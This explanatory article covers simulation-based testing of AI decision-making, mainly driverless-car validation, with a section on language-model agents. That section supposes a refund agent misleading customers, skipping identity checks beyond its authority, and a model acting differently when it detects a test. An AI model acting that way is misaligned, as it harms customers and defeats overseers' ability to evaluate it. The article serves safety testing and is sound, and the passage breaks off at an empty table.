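# Simulation-based training and testing of AI decision-making against safety requirements

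## What is simulation-based training and testing, and why is it used?

Simulation-based training and testing means running an AI system in a computer-simulated situation instead of a real one, either to teach it or to find out what it will do. Engineers use it for self-driving cars, aircraft collision-avoidance systems and robots, and more recently for AI systems that act through software, such as an assistant with access to a company's email and payment records. The failures that matter most in these systems are rare, so waiting for one takes too long. They also hurt people or cost money, so engineers don't want to provoke one in the real world as a test.

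A simulator is a program or model that computes how a situation responds to each action of the system under test, the AI system whose decisions testers are examining. A scenario is one specified situation and how it unfolds, including the other actors and the conditions. For example, a cyclist swerves around a parked van on a wet two-lane road at dusk as the car comes up behind. The system under test chooses its actions using a policy, a rule for selecting an action based on what it observes. In most current systems the policy is learned, so engineers did not write it and cannot read it directly. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that mathematical proof of a network's properties works for small neural networks but generally fails for those with millions or billions of parameters. Testers therefore treat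 the system as a black box, varying its inputs and observing its outputs.

Every test result holds only within some set of conditions, so a car's good performance on dry city streets is not evidence that it can drive safely in snow. The operational design domain is the range of roads, weather, speeds and tasks in which the developers intend the system to work.

Tests also differ in whether the system's actions affect what happens next. An open-loop test compares the system's choices with a fixed recording. If a human driver braked for a merging truck, the test checks at each moment whether the system would have braked too, but the truck moves as it did in the recording either way. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this to "stepping into a video replay". In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change the scene, so if the car brakes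 late, the gap shrinks and the truck's simulated driver has to react. This matters because small errors accumulate. A policy that drifts a few centimetres towards the kerb at each step ends up on the pavement in a closed-loop test, but it can look nearly perfect in an open-loop test because the recording puts the car back on the original path every time.

### The cycle of testing and repair

Simulation-based training and testing start from a safety requirement, which is a rule about what the system must always or never do, or a limit on how often it may fail. For example, a driverless car may be required never to enter a closed construction zone. The testers generate scenarios in which the car might enter one, such as when cones have been knocked over, the closure begins just past a bend, or a worker is waving traffic through by hand. They then run the system in each scenario. The simulator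 produces what the car's sensors would register, the policy picks an action, the simulator computes the next moment, and the cycle repeats until the scenario ends.

A person or a program then has to judge the run. In this example, a program can check whether the car crossed the boundary of the closure. But driving involves many requirements at once, and no team of people can watch every run, so the robotaxi company Waymo built an AI model, which it calls a critic, to look for undesirable driving both in simulation and on the road. Waymo argues that without a separate judge, the driving system would in effect be evaluating its own driving.

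When a run fails, engineers look for the cause and change the system, perhaps by training it on more cases of that kind or by adding a check that blocks certain actions. The fault may instead lie in the requirement. For example, a car can obey the rule about construction zones by stopping in a live freeway lane, in which case engineers need to add another rule. An overview from the Stanford AI Lab lists missing requirements among the problems that testing uncovers, along with programming errors and unexpected interactions between components.

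Engineers then test the changed system on new scenarios. The old ones are no longer very useful for measuring its performance, because the engineers have just fitted the system to them. A held-out test, whose scenarios differ from everything in training, shows whether the repair also works in cases other than those that prompted it.

After release, the developer and the regulator monitor the system in service, and what they see may start the cycle again. A recent example involves the same construction-zone requirement. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that incidents in May 2026 led to a restriction on Waymo's driverless freeway service in California. The company made corrections and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101. Six days later, the state's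 Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from driverless freeway operation, citing that incident and another involving Highway Patrol cars. By the regulator's account, the corrections had not fixed the problem, though Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions.

### Training, fault-finding and evidence

Developers use the same simulator for three purposes, and failing to distinguish them causes much confusion. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), for instance, presents simulation as a tool for both training and testing. It can serve both purposes, but a good result means something different in training than in testing.

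Training aims to change the policy, usually through reinforcement learning. The system tries actions, receives a numerical reward based on the outcome, and adjusts its policy to make actions with better outcomes more likely. This takes a very large number of attempts, many of them bad, and a bad attempt in a simulator uses only computing time. Training succeeds when the policy earns more reward than before, but that policy may still be unsafe because the reward may omit something important and the training scenarios cannot cover every situation.

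In fault-finding, testers keep the policy fixed and try to make it fail. Corso and colleagues describe this as a contest with an adversary that chooses disturbances, meaning anything in the surroundings that the tester may vary, such as sensor noise, the weather or the behaviour of other drivers. Falsification is the search for any simulated run in which the system breaks a requirement. One such run is enough to show that the requirement does not hold in the simulation, so testers can properly choose hostile and unrepresentative scenarios. With scenarios chosen this way, the number of failures found gives almost no information about how often failures occur. If a search finds 50 crashes in 1,000 runs, it does not follow that the car will crash on one drive in twenty, because the search was designed to find crashes.

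To produce evidence that a system is safe enough, testers need to estimate how often it would fail in its operational design domain, which fault-finding does not measure. They must either simulate scenarios in proportion to how often they occur in the real world, or simulate rare ones more often and weight the results to correct for it. Corso and colleagues treat estimating failure probability as a separate task and link it to acceptance and certification.

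Probably the most common mistake is to read too much into a search that finds no faults. Such a search is some evidence of safety, but its strength depends on how thoroughly the search covered the possibilities, which is hard to know. The Stanford AI Lab lists as an open problem how sure anyone can be that a system is safe when testing has found no failure. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several automated-driving companies, concludes that the most fundamental challenge is deciding whether the evidence is sufficient for a release, and that producing more evidence does not settle this. One participant who worked with structured safety arguments still found the top-level question, how safe is acceptable, hard to answer, partly because it may require ethical and legal judgement as well as engineering.

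### Why test driving is not enough

A more direct alternative to simulation is to drive the car on real roads and count its failures. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving that would take.

Their benchmark is the human record. Crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, which comes to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or a rate F of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. Suppose a driverless car is exactly that dangerous. Its chance of covering n miles with no death is (1 − F)ⁿ, which for so small an F is very nearly e^(−Fn). To claim with 95% confidence that the car is no worse than the benchmark, one needs a death-free distance so long that a car at the benchmark would manage it by luck only 5% of the time:

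n = −ln(0.05) / F = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A car as dangerous as the average human driver would cause about three deaths over that distance, and when three deaths are expected, the chance of seeing none is about one in twenty. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

This is the most favourable case. A single death on the way would, by the more general formula that Kalra and Paddock give, push the requirement to about 435 million miles. Stricter questions cost far more, as their results show, all at 95% confidence:

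| What the driving has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than this, given no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than the human one (with an 80% chance of detecting such an improvement) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

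The difficulty is therefore particular to rare events. A developer can measure minor crashes by driving, but not deaths, at least not before release.

The formula in the first row is now used in engineering practice. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) derives it as the stopping criterion for test driving in ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that can arise even when nothing in the vehicle has broken. According to the paper, the miles count only if the routes cover the relevant hazards, both known and unknown. For example, driving 275 million miles on an empty desert highway would satisfy the formula but provide very little evidence of safety.

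The calculation also assumes that the car doesn't change during testing, but its developers keep changing the software. After each change, someone has to show that the old miles still apply to the new version. Kalra and Paddock expected that, as the cars improved, verifying a change in performance would take many millions of miles.

Ten years later, Waymo has driven about as far as RAND's headline figure. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. This is strong evidence about serious crashes on the surface streets the comparison covers. It does not settle RAND's question about deaths, because the category combines them with serious injuries, which are much more common and so much easier to measure. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated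 vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constantly changing software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from the total mileage. Waymo uses the road record as a check after the fact. It decides whether a software version is safe enough before releasing it, when that version has driven few public miles or none, so much of the evidence has to come from somewhere other than the road.

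Simulation is the main candidate, both because it can cover a large volume of miles and because it can skip the uneventful ones that make up most real driving. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* that the field turned to scenario-based testing around 2017 because it recognised that the RAND mileages were impractical. Testers began to extract representative and dangerous situations from recorded traffic and run the system through those instead of accumulating distance.

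The volume of simulated driving is nonetheless very large. Waymo said in August 2026 that its critic examines millions of road miles each week "and tens of billions in simulation", though it is unclear whether the second figure is also weekly. These miles should not count as real miles in the formula above, because a simulated mile is only as informative as the simulator is realistic. The difference between the simulator and the road, called the reality gap, needs to be measured separately. Kalra and Paddock listed simulation as one of several supplements to road testing, and they warned that even with all of them some uncertainty would remain at release.

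### Machines and language-model agents

The systems trained and tested in simulation fall into two families. One consists of physical machines, such as cars, aircraft and robots. Their simulators have to compute how bodies move, what the sensors register, and how other traffic behaves. Testing whether a car avoids hitting pedestrians also requires simulated pedestrians who behave realistically. Sensor simulation has become very elaborate. Waymo (2026) describes a world model, a learned model that generates what a system would observe next given its actions. It produces both camera images and depth measurements from lidar, a laser-based sensor, including for events that the company's cars are very unlikely to record, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

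The other family consists of language-model agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email, files or a browser. Their simulators contain simulated people, documents and tools rather than physics. A simulator might include an inbox full of invented messages, a customer whose replies come from a second language model, and a payments system that records transfers without moving money. Suppose an agent is clearing a backlog of refund requests, and one customer asks it to send the money to someone else's account. The test is closed-loop in the same sense as before, so if the agent asks for proof of identity, the simulated customer answers and the conversation continues from there.

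Driving simulators and simulators for AI agents tend to have different weaknesses. Tyres, rain and reflections are hard to compute. A simulated office can run the same email server program as a real one, but its people and the months of history behind a real workplace are hard to imitate. A language model may also detect from the text that the customers and money are invented, and behave differently as a result, a problem with no close parallel in a car's braking policy.

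The RAND arithmetic applies only partly to agents that do office work. The formula works for any repeated trial, so 300 independent tasks with no failure would support the claim, at 95% confidence, that an agent fails on no more than about 1% of tasks of that kind. But office work has no obvious unit equivalent to the mile, and there is no national record of how often human clerks make the same mistake. Judging a run is also different, because a program can detect a collision from the positions of two vehicles, while deciding whether an agent misled a customer requires interpreting what the agent wrote.

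## How does a safety requirement become something a simulation can check?

A simulator cannot check a requirement such as "do not injure pedestrians" until engineers turn it into something a program can compute. They have to decide which events matter, what quantity to record and what value of it counts as failure. If they get any of these choices wrong, a dangerous car can pass the test or a safe one can fail it.

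### From hazard to verdict

Engineers usually start with a hazard analysis, a systematic study of how a system could cause harm in its operational design domain. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a car passes a row of parked vehicles and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The hazard is injury to the pedestrian. The car creates the danger by following its lane too fast to brake in time, and the hazardous event is the collision. The resulting safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

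The same analysis shows that the specification omitted the possibility of people in the hidden spaces between parked cars. Part of the remedy is to require labelled examples of hidden areas in the training data. A hazard analysis can therefore change how engineers train a system as well as how they test it.

The engineers then replace the goal with a measurable condition, such as "the gap between car and pedestrian never falls below 1 m", and give the scenario specific speeds and distances. The simulator records the gap at every time step, and a program compares it with the limit and returns a pass or fail. According to Nolte and colleagues, turning a broad safety measure into pass-fail criteria is still difficult, whether or not the system uses machine learning.

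Automating the translation introduces its own errors. In *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025) used a language model to turn written descriptions from a hazard analysis into simulator code. They judged 91.5% of 200 generated scenarios faithful to the description, so roughly one in twelve did not test what the analysis called for.

### "Always", "eventually" and the robustness value

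Engineers often write the condition in a formal language, which is less ambiguous than English and which a program can evaluate. A common choice is signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a threshold, for example "the gap is at least 1 m". "Always" means the statement holds at every moment, and "eventually" means it holds at some moment. In examples from Corso and colleagues, two aircraft must always avoid being less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time, and a vehicle must eventually, within 100 seconds, come within 10 feet of its goal.

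A useful specification needs both "always" and "eventually" rules, because a car that never leaves the garage satisfies every rule about keeping its distance without reaching its destination. An "eventually" rule also needs a deadline. Without one, no finite simulation can show that the car broke the rule, because it might have arrived after the run ended.

A bare pass or fail hides how close the run came to the limit. The robustness value keeps that information. For "always keep at least 1 m away", it is

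ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 1)

where d(t) is the gap in metres at time t. The formula takes the minimum because one bad moment is enough to break an "always" rule. For "eventually" it takes the maximum, because one good moment is enough. A program searching for failures can use the value as a guide, moving towards scenarios where it is lower.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) when a pedestrian steps into its path and stands still. The car covers 5 m during its 0.5 s reaction time and another 10² / (2 × 6) = 8.33 m while braking at 6 m/s², so it needs 13.33 m to stop.

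| Pedestrian steps out at | Time to collision at that moment | Smallest gap | Robustness value | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 1.5 s | 1.67 m | +0.67 | no impact |
| 13.5 m | 1.35 s | 0.17 m | −0.83 | no impact |
| 12 m | 1.2 s | 0 | −1 | 4 m/s |
| 8 m | 0.8 s | 0 | −1 | 8 m/s |

The car stops 17 cm short of the pedestrian at 13.5 m, but the run fails because the car must leave at least one metre.

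### What the measures miss

The two collisions in the table have the same minimum distance, zero, and the same robustness value, −1, although the impact at 8 m/s carries four times the energy of the one at 4 m/s. Minimum distance also doesn't reflect speed when there is no contact, so passing someone at a distance of 1.2 m scores the same at walking pace as at 50 km/h.

The result also depends on where the tester measures from. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) required a car to stay more than 2.5 m from a pedestrian at all times, measured from centre to centre. The car's centre was 2.1 m from its front bumper but only 0.95 m from its side, so the same limit left 0.4 m in front of the car and 1.55 m beside it, before subtracting anything for the pedestrian's body. When the team repeated the scenarios on a test track with a real car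 and a dummy, the car hit the dummy in a run with a minimum distance of 2.06 m and narrowly missed it in another with a minimum of 1.94 m, so the near miss scored worse than the collision.

Time to collision is the gap between two objects divided by their closing speed, or how long they would take to meet if neither changed speed. It reflects how fast they are approaching, which distance alone does not, but it can make a slow approach look safe even when the gap is small. In the run where Fremont and colleagues' car hit the dummy, the car was inching forward, and the recorded time to collision never fell below 2.1 s. In a run that met the requirement, it fell to 1.32 s. Two cars travelling side by side at the same speed, 30 cm apart, have no finite time to collision.

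Severity, often measured as speed at impact, separates bad crashes from mild ones but doesn't describe near misses. It is useful where some collisions are unavoidable. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, requires a car in town to slow by at least 20 km/h before hitting a pedestrian who was hidden from view. If the pedestrians in the table stepped out from behind a van, the car would meet this rule at 12 m, where it slows from 36 to about 14 km/h, but break it at 8 m, where it slows only to about 29 km/h.

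Combining several measures in one formula can mean comparing different units. Corso and colleagues warn that quantities with large numerical values can dominate the robustness value. If a specification joins "keep 1 m away" with "stay below 36 km/h", a car that speeds by 2 km/h on an empty road scores −2, which is worse than the −1 for a car that hits a pedestrian at a legal speed. Engineers can rescale the quantities, but then they have to decide how many kilometres per hour over the limit are as bad as being a metre too close.

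### Comparison with a careful driver

If a car hits someone who steps out 8 m ahead of it, the car may not be at fault. Many requirements therefore compare the system with a person. The new UN rules for automated driving, for example, require the system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026).

To apply such a standard in simulation, testers need a driver model, a program that reacts and brakes as the reference driver would. They repeat the scenario with the model in control of the car and the other road users moving exactly as before. If the model avoids the collision, testers class it as preventable and count it against the system under test. Otherwise, they class it as unpreventable.

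*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes a reference driver model, drawn from an earlier UN regulation on motorway lane keeping (Regulation 157), that reacts in 0.35 s and brakes at 6 m/s². Its figures illustrate the method, although they are not meant for pedestrians in town. At 10 m/s this driver would stop in 11.83 m, so the collision at 12 m in the table was preventable and the one at 8 m was not. If the driver took 0.4 s to react instead of 0.35 s, it would need 12.33 m, and the collision at 12 m would also be unpreventable.

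Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how much the choice of reference model affects which collisions count as preventable. They trained a simulated vehicle to provoke collisions and checked each collision against three reference models. The share counted as preventable was 88.7%, 79.7% or 97.1%, depending on the model. Of all the collisions, 73.8% were preventable under all three models and 2.2% under none, so the result depended on the model for about a quarter of them. The reference models could only brake, not steer. At roundabouts, where conflicts often come from the side, the share preventable under the main model fell to 57.5%.

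A driver model that takes over only when the danger appears also starts at the car's approach speed. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) argues that a reference driver should recognise a risk early enough to avoid an unnecessarily sharp response. Had the car in the example slowed to 7 m/s beside the parked vehicles, it would have stopped in 7.6 m, just short of the pedestrian at 8 m. The braking model classifies that collision as unpreventable, but a careful driver would have prevented it by slowing down several seconds earlier. Comparing the car with the braking model therefore misses the hazard that Nolte and colleagues identified, a speed too high for the surroundings.

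In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman conclude that the driver models in Regulation 157 need substantial improvement, partly because they do not reflect how urgent a situation is. Testers can also compare scenarios directly with recorded human behaviour. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) does this for scenarios in which another vehicle cuts in, grading each by the braking it requires. Scenarios in the top grade, "infeasible", require harder braking than any observed in human drivers.

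### Absolute rules and permitted failure rates

Some requirements allow no failure. For automated valet parking, where a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires the system to avoid all collisions with anything crossing or standing in its path. On ordinary roads the 2022 regulation is more lenient. When another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision only if the time to collision at that moment exceeds

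v / (2a) + 0.1 s + 0.15 s

where v is the closing speed and a is the car's braking, taken as 6 m/s². The added terms allow for starting the brakes and for the build-up to full force. At a closing speed of 60 km/h the threshold is 1.64 s. For a shuttle with standing passengers, whom hard braking could throw to the floor, the regulation assumes much gentler braking and the threshold rises to 3.63 s. Protecting the passengers therefore means excusing more collisions with other vehicles.

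A permitted failure rate is different, because a single run can't show whether a system meets it. The European Commission suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure. By the previous section's formula for test driving, showing on the road that a system meets this rate would take about 30 million hours without a death. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes how to estimate such a risk in simulation by multiplying how often each scenario occurs by the chance of a crash and the severity of the consequences, then adding up the results.

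A car that passes every individual test can still have an unacceptable crash rate. It might brake perfectly whenever another vehicle cuts in, yet provoke many cut-ins by lingering in other drivers' blind spots. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes two tests, one with pass-fail cases resembling a driving licence exam and one that estimates the crash rate in realistic simulated traffic. Conversely, a car with a good average can be consistently dangerous to a particular group, such as wheelchair users, and an absolute rule about that group would expose the fault.

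### Requirements on language-model agents

Some driving requirements have no agreed measure. Op den Camp and de Gelder cite a clause in Regulation 157 that requires the car to aim for stable motion in its lane to avoid confusing other road users. The regulation does not specify how to measure confusion, so the manufacturer has to show how the system behaves, and the authorities can check the evidence. Many of the most important requirements for language-model agents also lack an agreed measure.

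For the agent clearing a backlog of refund requests, engineers can turn "always refund the account that paid" into a simple check on the payment log. "Do not deceive the customer" is much harder to formalise. If the agent writes that a refund is on its way when the log shows no transfer, a program could in principle catch the contradiction, though nobody can list every way of phrasing it. But if the agent has rejected the claim and writes only that "refunds usually take five days", the customer will wrongly expect a refund even though the sentence is true. To call this deceptive, a judge has to consider what information the agent had, what it left out and what the customer would conclude.

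"Stay within your authority" has a similar difficulty. A manager who tells the agent to clear the backlog by Friday has not said whether it may skip identity checks to do so. The software's access permissions show what the agent can do, which may be far more than the manager would approve. Such requirements also have no natural equivalent of the robustness value, because no unit measures how close an honest message came to being deceptive.

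Testers therefore often write a rubric, a list of questions with instructions for answering them, and have a second language model apply it to the record of each run. For the refund agent, the questions might be whether any statement contradicted the agent's records, whether the agent withheld a fact that would have changed the customer's decision, and whether it acted without the necessary approval. The rubric replaces the formula, and the second model replaces the program that evaluates the formula. Unlike that program, the model may give different answers when it grades the same record more than once.

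A second model that judges the agent's record can make systematic errors. It may accept the agent's note that a manager approved a payment when no manager did, or overlook one line in a very long record. If it is closely related to the agent, it may share the agent's blind spots. Checking the payment log with an ordinary program removes some of these errors and leaves the second model to judge only what the program cannot check.

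The remaining errors matter most when violations are rare. Suppose an agent deceives customers in 1% of runs, and the judging model catches 95% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. In 1,000 runs it flags about 59, of which fewer than 10 are real, and the apparent rate of deception is 5.9%. If testers know the error rates, they can correct the estimate:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.059 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.01

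But the correction is sensitive to small changes in the estimated error rates. If the testers estimated the false-alarm rate at 6% instead of 5%, the formula would give a rate slightly below zero. They have to estimate these error rates by having people label a sample of runs, and those people may disagree about whether "refunds usually take five days" was a deception.

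## Where do simulated scenarios come from?

A hazard analysis describes scenarios in words, such as "a pedestrian steps out from between two parked vehicles". To simulate one, a person or program must choose a position, speed and starting time for everything in the scene, and these choices limit which failures the tests can reveal.

### From a sentence to a runnable case

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, divided this work into levels of detail that have since become common vocabulary in the field. A functional scenario describes the situation in words. A logical scenario turns the words into parameters and gives each a range, sometimes with a probability distribution or a condition that links several parameters. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a single value. For the pedestrian example, the levels might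 look like this:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional | A car passes a row of parked vehicles and a pedestrian steps out between two of them |
| Logical | Car speed 5–14 m/s; pedestrian appears 5–40 m ahead; pedestrian walks at 0–2 m/s |
| Concrete | Car speed 10 m/s; pedestrian appears 12 m ahead and stands still |

Only concrete scenarios can be run, and one logical scenario can yield any number of them. Even a concrete scenario does not fix the outcome, because the system under test controls how its own car moves. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) describes a further "abstract" level between the functional and the logical. An abstract scenario is a description that a computer can read but that does not yet contain numerical ranges.

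A scenario description language is used to write scenarios that a simulator can run. Each scenario file specifies the road, the actors and the triggers, such as a pedestrian starting to walk when the car is 12 m away. OpenSCENARIO is a standard format that different simulators can read, so two companies can run the same test. Scenic, which Fremont and colleagues used for their pedestrian tests, works at the logical level. The tester writes ranges, probabilities and conditions, and Scenic samples concrete scenes from them.

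Tests of the refund agent can follow the same steps. "A customer asks for the money to go to someone else's account" is a functional scenario. Its parameters are the amount, the reason given and the customer's persistence. A concrete scenario is one specific inbox with one simulated customer.

### Too many combinations

Suppose a logical scenario has six parameters, such as the two speeds, the distance, the rain, the light and the grip of the road, and the tester allows ten values for each. That makes a million concrete scenarios. If each takes ten seconds to run, one computer would need almost 116 days to run them all, and would have to start again after every change to the software.

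Combinatorial testing reduces the number by covering every combination of a few parameters rather than of all six. In pairwise testing, every value of each parameter must occur at least once with every value of each other parameter. The number of pairs to cover is

C(6,2) × 10² = 15 × 100 = 1,500

Testing every combination of six parameters with ten values each would take a million runs. Testers can instead cover every pair of values from two different parameters. There are 1,500 such pairs and each run covers 15, so at least 100 runs are necessary. A list of runs that covers all the pairs is called a covering array. *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026) describes a construction that handles up to 12 parameters with 11 values each in 121 runs. Testers with six ten-valued parameters can drop the spare columns and replace the eleventh value with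 any of the other ten, so they need between 100 and 121 runs.

Pairwise testing needs fewer runs because it leaves out most combinations of three or more values. Any three of these parameters have 1,000 possible combinations, and 121 runs can include at most 12% of them. For four parameters, the share is at most 1.2%. *Autonomous Systems*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a fatal crash between a car in autonomous mode and a white truck against a brightly lit sky. The truck's height and angle also contributed. A pairwise test could include white trucks with bright skies, and bright skies with that angle, without combining all four conditions.

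Most of the software failures NIST has examined involved one or two factors, and none involved more than six. NIST therefore recommends testing every combination of values for any four to six factors. With six parameters of ten values each, four-way coverage takes at least 10,000 runs, and six-way coverage takes all one million. It is uncertain how well the pattern carries over to neural networks, whose response to an image can depend on thousands of pixels at once. Some evidence from driving is encouraging. In a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues, which NIST quotes, three-way testing found every type of fault under study, while random and search-based testing missed some in at least one experiment.

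Even a complete set of combinations contains only the values on the tester's list. In the pedestrian example, the car passed at 15 m and failed at 13.5 m, so a list in steps of 5 m would miss where the failures begin. Search methods, which the next section covers, use earlier results to choose values near such a boundary.

### Rules, recordings and crash reports

One source for the parameters and their ranges is expert knowledge, including traffic law and technical standards. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a car manufacturer that specified logical scenarios from the UN regulation on lane keeping. Some testers store such knowledge in an ontology, a formal vocabulary of roads, vehicles and rules from which a program can derive scenarios.

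Scenarios from rules are easy to justify because each can be traced to the rule it tests. Experts can describe events that nobody has recorded, such as a traffic light showing red and green together. Experts are less reliable on how people drive, such as how small a gap drivers accept when they merge. Zhou and colleagues conclude that traditional methods of this kind suit well-regulated settings such as highways better than rare or highly interactive events in cities. They also warn that an ontology can become outdated as regulations and driving habits change.

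Recorded traffic provides realistic speeds and gaps, and shows how often each manoeuvre occurs at the recording site. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), for instance, contains concrete scenarios taken from drone recordings of German motorways and selected to match the UN lane-keeping regulation. But recordings contain very few crashes, and their accuracy varies. Zhou and colleagues describe a roadside network of 1,777 sensors that tracks vehicles along 157 km of highway with an average error of 2.14 m in the direction of travel. That is accurate enough to study traffic flow, but the error is more than twice the one-metre margin in the pedestrian requirement.

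Recorded vehicles also cannot react, so if the system under test brakes earlier than the original driver did, the recorded car behind drives into it. To prevent this, testers have to give the other vehicles a driver model, so the traffic is then only partly recorded.

Crash reports fill in some of what ordinary recordings lack. The US road-safety agency NHTSA has published a classification of crashes by what the vehicles were doing just beforehand, and researchers have built runnable scenarios from written reports and accident sketches. These scenarios start from events that led to a real crash. But reports seldom give every vehicle's position and speed over time, so whoever reconstructs the crash has to estimate them. The reports also describe the mistakes of human drivers and contain little about mistakes peculiar to driverless cars, such as stopping in a live freeway lane because the road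 ahead is closed.

### Generating a crash that could have happened

A learned traffic model is trained on recorded vehicle movements and generates new ones for all the vehicles in a scene. It can produce thousands of variations on one junction, with vehicles that respond to each other. Nearly all its training data are ordinary driving, so it learns little about what people do in the last seconds before a crash. If testers simply steer it towards collisions, the results can be unrealistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that with two earlier generators the other vehicles mostly kept accelerating into the conflict, whereas in real crashes they mostly slowed down.

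CrashSim starts from 1,000 recorded city scenes of 20 seconds each. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, receives an overhead picture and a written description of the scene and picks a vehicle that could plausibly cause a crash. CrashSim then finds the most similar case in a library of reconstructed real crashes and near-crashes. It copies how the vehicle in that case moved and when the stages of risk awareness, emergency response and collision began. Finally, a diffusion model, which turns random noise into vehicle paths step by step, generates traffic that follows the copied pattern. The stages are based on measurements such as distance, closing speed and braking, so "awareness" begins when the danger became measurable, which may not be when the driver noticed it.

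With this method the team built a set of more than 4,000 crash and near-crash scenarios. In real crashes, emergency response took up 32% of the sequence leading to a collision. In CrashSim's output it took up 22%, and without the crash library only 12%, so the library closed about half of the gap.

The mix of crash types was also fairly close to reality. Matching the real proportions across five broad categories would require moving about 9% of the generated scenarios to a different category. The match is partly due to the real crash statistics that the vision-language model received as guidance. Lane-change crashes were still too common because the original recordings contained many cars in adjacent lanes.

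Peng and colleagues then tested five planners, the parts of driving systems that choose the car's path. Their scores on a normalised scale differed by up to 0.08 in the ordinary scenes and up to 0.58 in the crash set. Hard scenarios can therefore separate planners that look almost equal in normal traffic, but the result does not show that the planners would rank the same way by crashes on real roads. The team built each scenario around the path the car took in the original recording, so a planner that drives differently may reach the conflict too early or too late to be tested by it. They plan to make the traffic more reactive in future work.

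Language models make scenarios quicker to write because they can turn a crash report, a paragraph of traffic law or an engineer's idea into simulator code. They can produce almost any scenario that words can describe, but a plausible description can lead to impossible motion, such as a car turning more sharply than its tyres allow. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews 91 studies and identifies 27 limitations of generative methods, including poor generalisation to cases that are scarce in the training data, which are often the cases testers want. Testers also can't use a language model's output to estimate how often an event happens, so they need another source for that.

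### The Waymo World Model

The methods above mostly specify where things are and how they move. A driving system that works from camera images also needs images, which a conventional simulator draws from three-dimensional models of streets and vehicles. A world model instead generates the sensor data directly.

Waymo announced its world model in February 2026. The company built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive, photorealistic scenes and was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Further training adapted it to driving and enabled it to generate lidar data that matches the format of the cars' own sensors. Waymo started with Genie 3 because a model trained only on a company's road data learns from a limited range of situations. Waymo's demonstrations include a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture and a pedestrian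 dressed as a T. rex.

Engineers can control the simulation through driving actions, scene layout and text. With driving actions, they can send the car along a different path from the one it took and see, for instance, whether it could have safely kept going where it yielded. Methods that reconstruct a recorded street tend to fail here because the original cameras didn't capture everything visible from the new path, but a world model can generate the missing parts. Through the scene layout, engineers can change the road, set the traffic signals, place other road users and decide what they do. With text, they can change the weather or the time of day, or request a new scene.

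The model can also convert ordinary dashcam or phone video into a simulation with both camera and lidar data. Waymo considers these its most realistic simulations because they start from actual footage. The model has to infer the lidar data, though, because an ordinary camera does not measure depth. Image quality also becomes harder to keep stable as a simulation continues. Waymo says a more efficient version of the model can run longer, realistic scenes with much less computing.

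The announcement includes demonstration clips as evidence of realism, but no figures for how accurately generated lidar matches measured lidar or how closely the scene follows a commanded path. There may be no real recordings to compare with some of the strangest scenes.

Clips alone are weak evidence because a convincing video can still show the wrong response to the car's actions. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two openly available driving world models, Vista and Epona. Each of the 400 clips used was paired with a command for one of eight manoeuvres, and a separate model estimated which manoeuvre and path the generated video showed.

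| Measure | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
|---|---|---|
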